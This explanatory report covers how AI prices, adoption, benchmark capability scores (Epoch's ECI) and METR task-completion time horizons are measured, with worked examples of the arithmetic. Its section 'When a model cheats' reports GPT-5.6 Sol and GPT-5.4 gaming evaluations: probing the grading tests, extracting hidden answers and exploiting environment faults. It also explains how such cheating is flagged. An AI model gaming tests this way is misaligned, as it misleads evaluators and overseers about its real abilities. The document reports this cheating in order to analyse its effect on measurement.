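Its customers are also unusual. Demirer and colleagues describe them as mainly app developers, many at young companies. Programming accounts for nearly half of recent tokens, and role-play and technology for about 15% each. Programmers choose the most capable models on average, while people who need translations choose much weaker ones. The average price can therefore rise when programming grows faster than translation, even if every customer keeps paying the same price.

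Demirer and colleagues checked their findings against records from Microsoft's cloud service Azure, whose customers probably include more established companies. These records include cached tokens, but they end in June 2025 and cover only the models that Microsoft hosted. Microsoft did not host Anthropic's models at the time, so a company that moved its work to Claude would appear to use less AI.

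Firms also switch models less readily than turnover on OpenRouter might suggest. More than half of firms used a single model in a given month. The share using several doubled from about 25% to 50% between mid-2023 and mid-2025, but most of those firms still sent over 90% of their tokens to one model. A cheap new model on the price frontier may not affect these firms for months.

The two groups of customers may have moved in opposite directions. YipitData, a company that sells market data, found that large cloud customers were shifting towards high-end models in 2026, with little change in effective prices. The combined price for these customers and OpenRouter's fell by only 6% from the start of 2026 to the time of YipitData's report, after falling by 39% in the second half of 2025. OpenRouter's price alone fell by 44% in that half-year. The 44% fall is compatible with the flat year that Demirer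 and colleagues describe, since a fall from $4 to $2.24 would stay within their range for output prices.

| Source | Buyers covered | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp | US businesses that use its token-tracking software, with a lean towards technology firms | Households, foreign companies and businesses that don't use Ramp |
| OpenRouter, used by Demirer and colleagues, Zhu and The Grid | Mainly app developers and startups | Customers who buy directly from a developer or a large cloud company |
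| Azure, used by Demirer and colleagues | Microsoft's business customers, up to June 2025 | Models that Microsoft did not host |
| Vercel | Applications that use its gateway | Most office use and customers of other gateways |

The Vercel and Ramp samples can show prices moving in different directions as well as at different speeds. Vercel's average price rose by almost 20% in May 2026 and held steady in June, so even after falling in July it was slightly above its April level. Ramp's price was falling from its March peak over roughly the same period.

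These effective prices exclude flat monthly chatbot subscriptions, because subscribers don't pay by the token. Free models can also distort the average. If a tracker counts only paid tokens, as Demirer and colleagues did where they could, and users of a $0.20 model move to a free one, the average price of the remaining tokens goes up.

### A new question that looked like growth

Surveys can reach businesses that marketplaces and payment firms miss, but a change in the survey can be mistaken for a change in the economy. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a national sample of firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Until October 2025, it asked about using AI "in producing goods or services". In November, the bureau replaced those words with "any of its business functions", as the Federal Reserve (2026) notes under its chart of the series.

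*Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (St. Louis Fed, 2026) reports that measured adoption jumped from about 10% to 17% of firms when the survey question changed. It attributes the jump to firms that already used AI in areas such as marketing, administration and finance. A reader who joined the two series without knowing about the new question would conclude that adoption had grown by 70% within weeks. In the European Union, where the main survey asks about each use, only about 21% of the firms that use AI apply it to production.

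Growth was much slower after the change. From December 2025 to May 2026, the share stayed between 17% and 20%, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

An analyst could link the two series by multiplying the old figures by 1.7, which would raise the share of firms that reported using AI in early 2025 from 7% to about 12%. But this assumes that AI use in offices and in production grew at the same rate, which nobody can check because the survey didn't ask both questions throughout. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* supports the new wording but reports that a Census economist opposed it for this reason. Asking half of the firms each version for a few months would have measured how much the new wording changed the results.

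Adoption figures also depend on how firms are weighted. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighting firms by number of employees raised the figure to 32%, because large firms use AI more. Both figures are below the 43.8% of businesses in Ramp's index that were paying Anthropic alone in August 2026. The later date may explain a little of the gap, but most of it probably reflects the kind of business that uses Ramp.

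## How are many benchmarks combined into one capability score?

Researchers who track AI ability have to keep changing their tests because, according to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Measuring a longer trend therefore requires combining several tests, and a new test is usually harder than the one it replaces. If a model scores 90% on the old test and 30% on the new one, a chart that simply joined the two series would show a sharp drop even though the model hasn't become worse.

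A very hard test can't separate weak models, so starting with one doesn't solve the problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho, Denain and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, gives the example of GPT-1 and GPT-2, which would both score 0% on FrontierMath even though GPT-2 was substantially more capable. The paper sets out the method behind the ECI, which estimates each test's difficulty along with each model's capability.

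### Capability, difficulty and slope

The method rests on one equation:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is a model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly the score rises around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes differ. The last two rows of the table apply the equation to more capable models.

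| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 165 | 83% | 98% |
| 170 | 88% | 99% |

On ARC-AGI, a model with an ECI of 150 scores 24 percentage points higher than one with an ECI of 145, but a model at 170 scores only one point higher than one at 165, a difference that random variation between runs could easily hide. WeirdML separates models less sharply near its difficulty level but can distinguish them over a wider range of ECI scores. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, compared with 13 on ARC-AGI.

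The logit of the expected score is α(C − D). Each extra ECI point therefore multiplies the odds of success (the score divided by the shortfall from 100%) by e^α, whatever the model's current ECI. The factor is 1.08 on WeirdML and 1.23 on ARC-AGI.

### Linking tests through shared models

Suppose three models have each taken an old test or a new one, and only the middle model has taken both. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose both tests have a known slope of 0.1 and the old test's difficulty is 100.

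| | Old test | New test | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early model | 50% | Not taken | 100 |
| Middle model | 80% | 20% | 114 |
| Late model | Not taken | 50% | 128 |

The early model scores 50% on the old test, so both are at 100. The middle model's 80% on the old test means odds of 4 to 1, and ln 4 / 0.1 is about 14, so it is at 114. Its odds on the new test are 1 to 4, so that test is 14 points higher, at 128. The late model scores 50% on the new test, so it is also at 128, which is 28 points ahead of the early model even though they have no test in common. The equation also predicts that the early model would score 6% on the new test and the late model 94% on the old one.

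The comparison between the early and late models depends on the middle model. If the middle model had scored 30% on the new test, perhaps because it had seen some of the questions in training, the new test would appear easier and the late model's estimate would drop to 122. Its lead over the early model would shrink from 28 points to 22, even though neither model's answers had changed. Four scores are also too few to determine the slopes. If the new test's slope were 0.2 instead of 0.1, the late model's estimate would be 121.

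Fits to real data therefore need many overlapping results. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* reports that the current fit covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models. The fit still includes old tests such as MMLU because they connect the models of 2023 to later ones, though few people would use them to compare new models. Before fitting, Epoch rescales scores so that random guessing counts as zero and a perfect score is possible on tests with known errors.

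Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index adds hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Few results link those benchmarks to the public ones, so scores on Anthropic's version aren't comparable with published ECI scores.

### The two fixed points

Test scores alone can't determine where the scale starts or how large a point is. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves C − D unchanged, so the predicted scores stay the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Whoever builds the scale therefore has to choose two values to fix its starting point and the size of a point.

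Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81 and GPT-5 2.65. On the published index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150, so the gap of 0.84 between them becomes 20 points. GPT-4 would then be at 125.

Converting scores from one scale to the other changes the percentage differences between models but not the ratios between gaps. On both scales, the gap between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a quarter of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

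Epoch AI also intends the steps on its scale to be equal, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. That depends on whether the S-shaped curve describes every benchmark well and whether the links between old and new tests are sound. Zhu found that removing six suspect benchmarks left the ranking of models almost unchanged but altered the spacing between their scores. Epoch's fit includes all six.

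### How much one number can describe

A single capability score predicts most benchmark results fairly well. Ho and colleagues report that it accounts for an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. Several Claude models do better than predicted on the programming test SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images. Gemini models do better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues take these differences as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google train for different skills.

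A specialised model can get a misleadingly low score. In an Epoch AI table with data from 1 September 2026, DeepSeek Coder 33B, a programming model from 2023, has an ECI of 95.6, while Llama 2-7B, a general model about a fifth of its size, has 98.4.

Ho and colleagues checked capability scores against METR's time horizons, which aren't based on exam-style tests. The scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. That was good evidence for combining tests, but the check is harder to repeat now because Epoch includes METR's time horizons among its 59 benchmarks, which guarantees some agreement between the two measures.

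The choice of benchmarks also affects the score. If Epoch AI split one test into two similar halves and entered them separately, the test would count twice. Developers can also train for particular benchmarks, and Epoch sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the ECI would understate how far those models trail closed ones.

For each benchmark, Epoch takes a model's best score across settings such as the amount of reasoning. The ECI therefore reflects what a model can do with no limit on cost, and doesn't measure how much that performance costs.

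### The Bayesian version of November 2026

On 4 November 2026, Epoch announced a new way of fitting the index, according to *Our latest work*, Epoch AI's list of publications. The new method uses the same equation for the expected score but treats error differently.

The original method used least squares, which minimizes the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores. A gap of five percentage points counted equally whether the predicted score was 50% or 95%. The new method expects less scatter near the ends of the scale. It sets the standard deviation of a score to 2σ√(μ(1 − μ)), where μ is the expected score and σ is the benchmark's noise level. With σ at 0.1, the standard deviation is 10 points for an expected score of 50% and 4.4 points for one of 95%, so a five-point gap is more informative at 95%. Because σ varies by benchmark, a benchmark with erratic results has less influence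 than a consistent one.

The requirements for including a model also became stricter. Ho and colleagues accepted any model with at least four benchmark scores. Epoch AI now requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%, the range in which a test distinguishes between models reasonably well.

Epoch's earlier uncertainty intervals came from 500 bootstrap samples, datasets made by randomly redrawing from the original results. The Bayesian method instead generates thousands of sets of values for all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes, and sets that fit the results better come up more often. A model's ECI is its average capability across these sets, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th. Epoch says the change gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and lets it compare models directly. For example, if one model is ahead of another in 3,800 of 4,000 sets,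 the estimated probability that it is more capable is 95%, even if their separate intervals overlap.

The intervals describe a model's position relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, whose scores Epoch fixes in every set, so they still leave out uncertainty about those two models. In the September table, GPT-5.1's interval was 2.3 points wide, compared with 6.4 for the leading model, probably in part because GPT-5.1 is so similar to one of the fixed models. The method changed between September and December, so a difference in interval width between those months could reflect the new method as well as any change in the evidence.

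A model's score can change even when the method doesn't, because each fit uses all the data at once. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.99 in an earlier Epoch AI table and 153.06 in September 2026. The November change re-estimated every model's score except the two fixed ones. A difference between scores published before and after 4 November could therefore reflect the revision rather than progress, so a trend should use scores from a single fit.

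Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest score in the September data, 162.5, with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8. Three other models were within 1.5 points of it, too close to tell which was best. By mid-November, under the new method, Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led the index. Epoch AI also tried both models on tasks from its own staff's work, and neither met the standard it expects of an employee.

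### An average that starts again

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of scores on a set of tests, and it doesn't estimate how difficult each test is. The company replaces tests as they become too easy for new models. The index has the advantages that models are scored on the same tests and that anyone can see what goes into the number. But an unchanged model's score falls when harder tests replace easier ones.

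Aigazine reported that GPT-5.2, for example, shared first place on version 3.0 of the index with a score of 73. Version 4.0 replaced saturated knowledge tests with harder business tasks, and *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* shows GPT-5.2 still in first place, but with a score of 51. Replacing a few tests can cause a fall that large. If a model averages 73% over ten equally weighted tests, replacing three on which it scores 90% with three on which it scores 17% lowers the average to 51%.

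On 16 June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.1, which upgraded three tests, dropped one and gave more weight to agents' work. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the models that grade some of the answers, which raised scores slightly. The table shows the highest score at four points in time, with the June figures taken from a copy in MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026). The last column gives each model's ECI from the same September 2026 fit.

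| Version of the Artificial Analysis index | Leading model | Index score | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | GPT-5.2, tied with Gemini 3 Pro | 73 | 153.3 |
| 4.0 | GPT-5.2 | 51 | 153.3 |
| In use on 7 June 2026, before 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 157.7 |
| 4.1.1, August 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 161.6 |

The best model in August 2026 scored eight points higher than GPT-5.2 on the ECI, but it would appear less capable if the index scores were read as one series. The small rise from 61.4 to 63 is no easier to interpret, because the models, tests, weights and graders all changed in between.

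Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1, which combines nine tests. Raschka, who uses the index in a gallery of model designs, lists four weighted categories for version 5: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Scores on this version can't be compared with those in the table. Extending a trend across versions requires running the older models on the new tests, which is impossible once a developer has withdrawn a model.

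An average also counts every percentage point on a test equally, although a gain near the top of the scale represents more progress. The index is useful for comparing models on one version at one time, but the ECI is better for measuring a rate over several years.

### How much less computation does training need?

A long series of capability scores can also show how quickly developers learn to train models with less computation. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the training computation needed for a given level of performance had fallen about threefold a year. Their data covered 2012 to 2023 and concerned pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The threefold yearly gain from Gundlach and colleagues instead concerned the cost of running a model.

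*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* repeats the exercise with capability scores, using a simple relationship:

C = k × ln F + b

F is the computation used in training, k is the gain in capability from using more of it, and b represents the quality of the methods and data. Developers improved their methods and increased their computation at the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated k from families of models that Meta had trained in different sizes with the same methods. Within a family, b is constant, so any difference in capability should come from F.

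They found an average k of 0.168 on the original scale, where GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart. Using ten times as much computation with the same methods would therefore add 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39 units, a little over a third of that gap. They then calculated b for each model at the capability frontier and found that b rose by 0.297 a year. At that rate, the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

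Since k is in the exponent, a small error in it has a large effect:

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly fall in computation, most capable models | Yearly fall in computation, most efficient models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold (2 to 10) | 8-fold (6 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold (1 to 10) | 4-fold (3 to 6) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold (7 to 50) | 30-fold (20 to 40) |

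Each family has only four models. The LLaMA 3.1 result looked suspicious, but the paper kept it because there was no strong reason to exclude it, so the range runs from no improvement to a 50-fold fall. The last column follows the models with the highest b at each date instead of the most capable ones, and gives a central estimate of ninefold. This excludes models that reached the frontier just by spending heavily on computation, much as Gundlach and colleagues' price filter excluded models that were poor value.

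A move from threefold to sixfold doesn't establish that progress has sped up. Three is well within the range around the sixfold figure, and the newer estimate uses the scores of finished models, which benefit from training after the first stage. The method also assumes that better techniques save the same proportion of computation for small and large models. There was too little data to test this.

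### Catching up is easier than leading

A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that the training computation needed to reach a given score fell much faster, by 16-fold to 60-fold a year, for models released between 2023 and 2025. The researcher applied the threshold method to several scores on the Artificial Analysis index, using training computation in place of price. The median of the resulting rates was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average, with weights the researcher chose by judgement, was close to 60-fold.

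These rates describe how quickly other developers can match an existing result. Suppose a company uses 1,000 units of computation to train the first model with an ECI of 150. A year later, partly by training on that model's answers, a competitor reaches the same score with 50 units, a twentyfold reduction. Now suppose that reaching 160 for the first time would have taken 6,000 units with last year's methods and takes 2,000 with this year's. The reduction at the frontier is only threefold because developers have no better model to learn from.

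The catch-up rate affects how soon a new ability spreads to developers with smaller budgets, while the frontier rate affects how fast the best models would improve if spending on computation stopped growing. The frontier rate is harder to measure because nobody trains an enormous model with outdated methods just to test it. Researchers have to estimate the result from smaller models, as Ho and colleagues did with Meta's models.

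One critic argued that the catch-up estimate depended on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, two models widely thought to have used a lot of computation to make up for inefficient methods. When the researcher removed both, the median stayed at 16, but the weighted average fell from 57 to 44. The critic accepted that their claim was wrong, but still thought the drop in the average was large for two models to cause.

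The spread of the results is a more serious problem. The rate was twofold a year at one score, based on two models released five weeks apart, and 30,000-fold at another, based on six models released within seven months. As with Epoch's 900-fold price trend, a few models released close together can produce almost any yearly rate. The median of 16 deserves more weight than the average of 60 because it is less sensitive to these extremes.

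Even the median may overstate how much training has improved. Developers are more likely to have trained newer models with the benchmarks in mind, and newer models are more likely to reason at length before answering. Reasoning moves part of the cost from training to use, where this calculation doesn't count it. The researcher replied that reasoning is itself an improvement in method, which is fair, but a buyer still pays for the longer answers. Some of the early index scores were estimates of unclear origin, although starting the data in July 2024 barely changed the median.

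The two sides expected similar rates. The researcher's overall forecast for the following year was a 20-fold fall, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. The critic forecast how much computation it would take by September 2026 to score 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, about what DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored a year earlier. The critic's central figure implied a 13-fold fall, with an 80% interval from about 4 to 63. The index has since changed versions. In June 2026 its top model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 61.4, though its ECI was almost 13 points above DeepSeek's, so checking the forecast would require running newer models on the old tests.

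## How does task length become a growth rate?

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs AI agents on the same tasks, and finds the task length at which each agent succeeds half the time. It then plots the horizons of record-setting models against their release dates and fits a line.

### From human times to a success curve

Time Horizon 1.1, the suite METR adopted in January 2026, contains 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times contractors who have about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can.

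METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken by people who completed it successfully. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours, whereas the ordinary average would be two and a half. When METR has no reliable human times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time a tester needed when checking the task.

Each agent attempts every task several times, usually six or eight, and METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. It then fits this curve to the agent's results:

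success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon (the task length at which its success rate is 50%), and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Epoch AI uses the same S-shaped curve for the ECI, but with an estimated difficulty in place of the logarithm of human time.

Suppose a fictional agent makes the same number of attempts at each of five task lengths:

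| Task length | Attempts that succeed | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 79% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 72% | 67% |
| 2 hours | 48% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 26% | 33% |
| 8 hours | 25% | 20% |

The best fit has h at two hours and β at 1. With that slope, every doubling of task length halves the odds of success. The odds are 4 to 1 at half an hour, 2 to 1 at one hour and even at two hours, so the 50% horizon is two hours, although the agent passed slightly fewer than half of its attempts at that length. In its real fits, METR also gives less weight to each task from a large family of similar ones, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

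The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so the formula gives h × (1/4)^(1/β). For the fictional agent, that is a quarter of two hours, or 30 minutes. Recent models have shallower curves, which widens the gap between the two horizons. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes, which implies a slope of about 0.6.

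Thomas Kwa, a lead author on METR's original 2025 paper, wrote in a note for METR (2026) that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. The fictional agent's curve reaches 98% at tasks of about two and a half minutes, but no existing test could confirm a figure like that. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length. If 2% of those tasks were broken, every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

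A model's success rate on individual tasks as long as its 50% horizon can be far from 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes on METR's original suite. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so retrying would help only with that last group.

### A line through the record models

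METR plots the logarithm of each record model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time.

In January 2026, METR (2026) published doubling times for three periods, on both its original suite and the new one. The table below gives them in days, with METR's confidence intervals where it reported them. The last two columns convert the new suite's figures into a yearly growth factor and the time the horizon would take to grow from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes to 167 hours, a month of full-time work.

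| Models released | Original suite | New suite | Yearly factor | Months to reach 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 196 | 3.6 | 32 |
| Since 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) | 6.9 | 21 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 | 17 | 14 |

The yearly factor at the bottom is almost five times the one at the top, although all three fits end with the same models. The later models lie above the long-run line, so dropping the early ones makes the fit steeper. On the new suite, the GPT-4 version from March 2023 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes and the November version has 3.6. A fit that starts in 2023 therefore includes a flat stretch that a fit starting in 2024 leaves out.

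Each of these lines is fitted to only a few models. METR ran 14 models on the new suite, and 11 of them count as records. For the fit since 2019, it added its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which it did not rerun. The fit since 2024 must use fewer than 11 models because it excludes GPT-4. METR gave no interval for that fit. The original suite had 33 models, of which 17 were records.

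The fit since 2023 gives a doubling time of 107 to 161 days, or between 4.8-fold and 11-fold growth a year. This range is wide but excludes the long-run rate of 3.6-fold. The 17-fold rate has much weaker support and is better treated as a description of two years than as a law. Kwa summarizes what the paper established more cautiously, as a doubling every six to seven months over the long run, with little confidence in the exact horizon of any one model.

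### What the revisions changed

METR built the new suite by adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and updating 53. It more than doubled the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more, from 14 to 31. It also moved its tests to different software, which made little difference in METR's own comparison.

The new tasks lowered the horizons of old models and raised those of new ones. The horizons of the two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. This made the trend line steeper, so the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR describes this drop of about a fifth as progress being 20% more rapid, but the yearly growth factor rose by half, from 4.6 to 6.9.

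METR points out that the new doubling time lies within the interval for the old one, but explains that the interval describes the range of results expected from an entirely new set of tasks. Most of the tasks in the new suite came from the old one, so the two results should have been much closer than the interval allows. METR attributes the change to a slightly different distribution of difficulty among the new tasks, which it selected without a rigid rule.

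In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The code had included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. For a strong model, a shallow curve exaggerates the 50% horizon. If a model succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks and the curve passes through that point, a slope of 0.7 puts the 50% horizon at about 7 hours, while a slope of 0.6 puts it at about 10. Alexander Barry, in an analysis for METR (2026), reports that the correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones.

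The correction affects the level of the horizons more than their growth rate. Horizons rose from about six minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Judging by the end points alone, lowering the final value by 20% would lengthen a doubling time of 89 days to only about 94 days.

### Running out of long tasks

A task suite can give a good estimate of a model's 50% horizon only if it has plenty of tasks shorter than that horizon and plenty that are longer. Time Horizon 1.1 has few tasks of 16 hours or more and none longer than 30 hours. Within weeks of introducing this expanded suite, METR (2026) described it as nearly saturated.

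Near this ceiling, short tasks can affect the horizon as much as long ones. Barry took Claude Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on a task under 15 minutes to a success. This strictly improved the record, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fit shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures allowed a steeper curve, which also almost doubled the 80% horizon, to more than two hours.

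Other reasonable choices also move the result for Opus 4.6:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Different curve shapes | Up to 35% lower |
| Private tasks only | 40% lower (7 hours 11 minutes) |
| Tasks over eight hours counted as eight | 10–15% lower |
| Correction for errors in human times | About 25–40% lower, very uncertain |

The effect of leaving out public tasks came almost entirely from the suite's five RE-Bench tasks, machine-learning research problems on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry found no sign that the model had memorised RE-Bench. He takes the result as evidence that a handful of tasks can greatly affect the estimate. None of these changes moves the horizon outside its confidence interval, partly because the interval is so wide. Since most of them lower the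 estimate, 12 hours was probably too high.

The next record model, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, was further into the region without data. METR added it to its chart in May 2026 with a horizon of at least 16 hours and a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite. The top of that interval is more than six times the bottom. At a doubling every 131 days, the horizon would take almost a year to grow that much, so this one result is too imprecise to show whether the trend had continued, sped up or slowed.

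### When a model cheats

METR (2026) ran into a different problem in June, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often exploited faults in the test environment or used prohibited methods. It sometimes hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it, and in another case it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model it had tested on its standard harness.

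METR's usual rule is to count a cheating attempt as a failure. It also calculated the horizon under two other rules:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A small example shows how the rule can have such a large effect. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at eight-hour tasks. It solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if METR counts the cheating attempts as failures, 50% if it leaves them out, and 70% if it counts them as successes. With a slope of 0.6, the 50% horizon would be 2, 8 or 33 hours, respectively.

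Counting cheating as failure is the right rule for a buyer who wants the work done as specified. That rule may understate what the model can do, since Sol might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on if cheating had been impossible. Excluding the cheating attempts avoids this problem, but it left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes measures skill at finding loopholes along with skill at the task.

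METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. That is sensible, but it uses the trend to interpret the model, so Sol can't serve as fresh evidence for the trend. Plotting 11.3 hours would suggest no progress since Opus 4.6 in February, while plotting 270 hours would suggest a more than twentyfold increase in four months.

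Sol may not have been the first case. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an article labelled as AI-generated, gives GPT-5.4 a horizon of 5.7 hours under the usual rule and 13 hours with cheating allowed. If those figures are right, allowing cheating lengthened GPT-5.4's horizon by a factor of about two, compared with more than 20 for Sol. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag possible cheating, then has people review the flagged attempts. Undetected cheating still counts as success, so a model that cheats more skilfully would get a longer horizon.

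### Cyber tasks at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute applies the same idea to hacking tasks. It first estimated that the horizon doubled every 8 months, or grew 2.8-fold a year, then shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold a year. By May 2026, the newest models had exceeded even the faster trend.

The revised figure starts with the reasoning models of late 2024, so METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days (6.4 months) is the wrong comparison. METR's fit since 2024 covers a more similar period and gives a considerably shorter doubling time of 89 days (2.9 months).

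The institute uses an 80% success rate, while METR's headline figure uses 50%. This makes the institute's horizons much shorter but doesn't necessarily change how fast they grow. If every model's curve has the same slope, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so both double at the same pace. METR reports that its own 50% and 80% trends are very similar. But the growth rates would differ if the slope changed. If older models had a slope of 0.6 and newer ones 0.7, the 80% horizon would have grown 1.4 times as much as the 50% horizon.

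That leaves the type of task as a possible reason for the difference. METR's suite is mostly programming and machine learning, with some cybersecurity, and models can improve at different speeds in different fields. The two trends lend each other some support, because both show horizons doubling within months on tasks that different organisations chose, but they don't confirm a common rate.

### Errors in the human times

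When METR released the new suite, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the other lengths were estimates. Barry compared estimates with later timings and found that about 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. A single person's timed attempt is also imprecise, falling within a factor of three of the true length about 80% of the time.

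Such errors don't simply cancel out. A task can rank among the longest in the suite partly because someone overestimated its length, so the longest tasks are probably shorter on average than METR's figures indicate. Models that succeed at them then get horizons that are too long.

Kwa replies that even large errors in task length would have little effect on the growth rate, because task lengths in the suite span a factor of about 10,000 and adding random noise to them barely changed the trend. This is convincing for the long-run trend but less so for the recent one. Suppose errors in the long tasks have made the latest horizons twice as long as they should be. Horizons grew almost ten-thousandfold from GPT-2's two seconds in 2019 to 320 minutes in 2025, so correcting the error would lengthen the doubling time only from 196 days to about 212. They have grown only about fiftyfold since 2024,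 so the same correction would lengthen the doubling time for that period from 89 days to about 107. Kwa acknowledges a version of this objection from his colleague Tom Cunningham, that a systematic error in the long tasks could distort METR's estimate of how much progress accelerated in 2025.

Measured task lengths also depend on who is timed. METR's contractors lack the background an employee would have, so METR thinks its times are probably too long for an expert already familiar with the work. On the other hand, METR ignores failed attempts. Counting them would raise the measured lengths, because a task that someone gives up on after six hours probably takes longer than that. A consistent bias in either direction would shift every horizon by the same proportion and leave the doubling time unchanged.

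### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that software can check. Most jobs also require knowledge of earlier decisions, cooperation with other people, and judgement about what counts as a good result. METR accepts this criticism and recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole.

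Developers can also turn any task that software can grade into training material. Kwa concedes that to avoid overstating real-world performance, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the AI companies build for training, which is hard.

The horizon varies with the kind of work. When METR applied its method to other fields, it found similar horizons for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter ones for operating a computer by sight. The horizons in these fields also grew exponentially, which supports METR's estimate of the growth rate more than its estimate of the level. The idea that longer tasks are harder for AI has at least one exception. On SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's set of paid freelance programming jobs, a job's price didn't predict whether a model would succeed, although price should roughly reflect the hours required. Kwa says he still doesn't know why.

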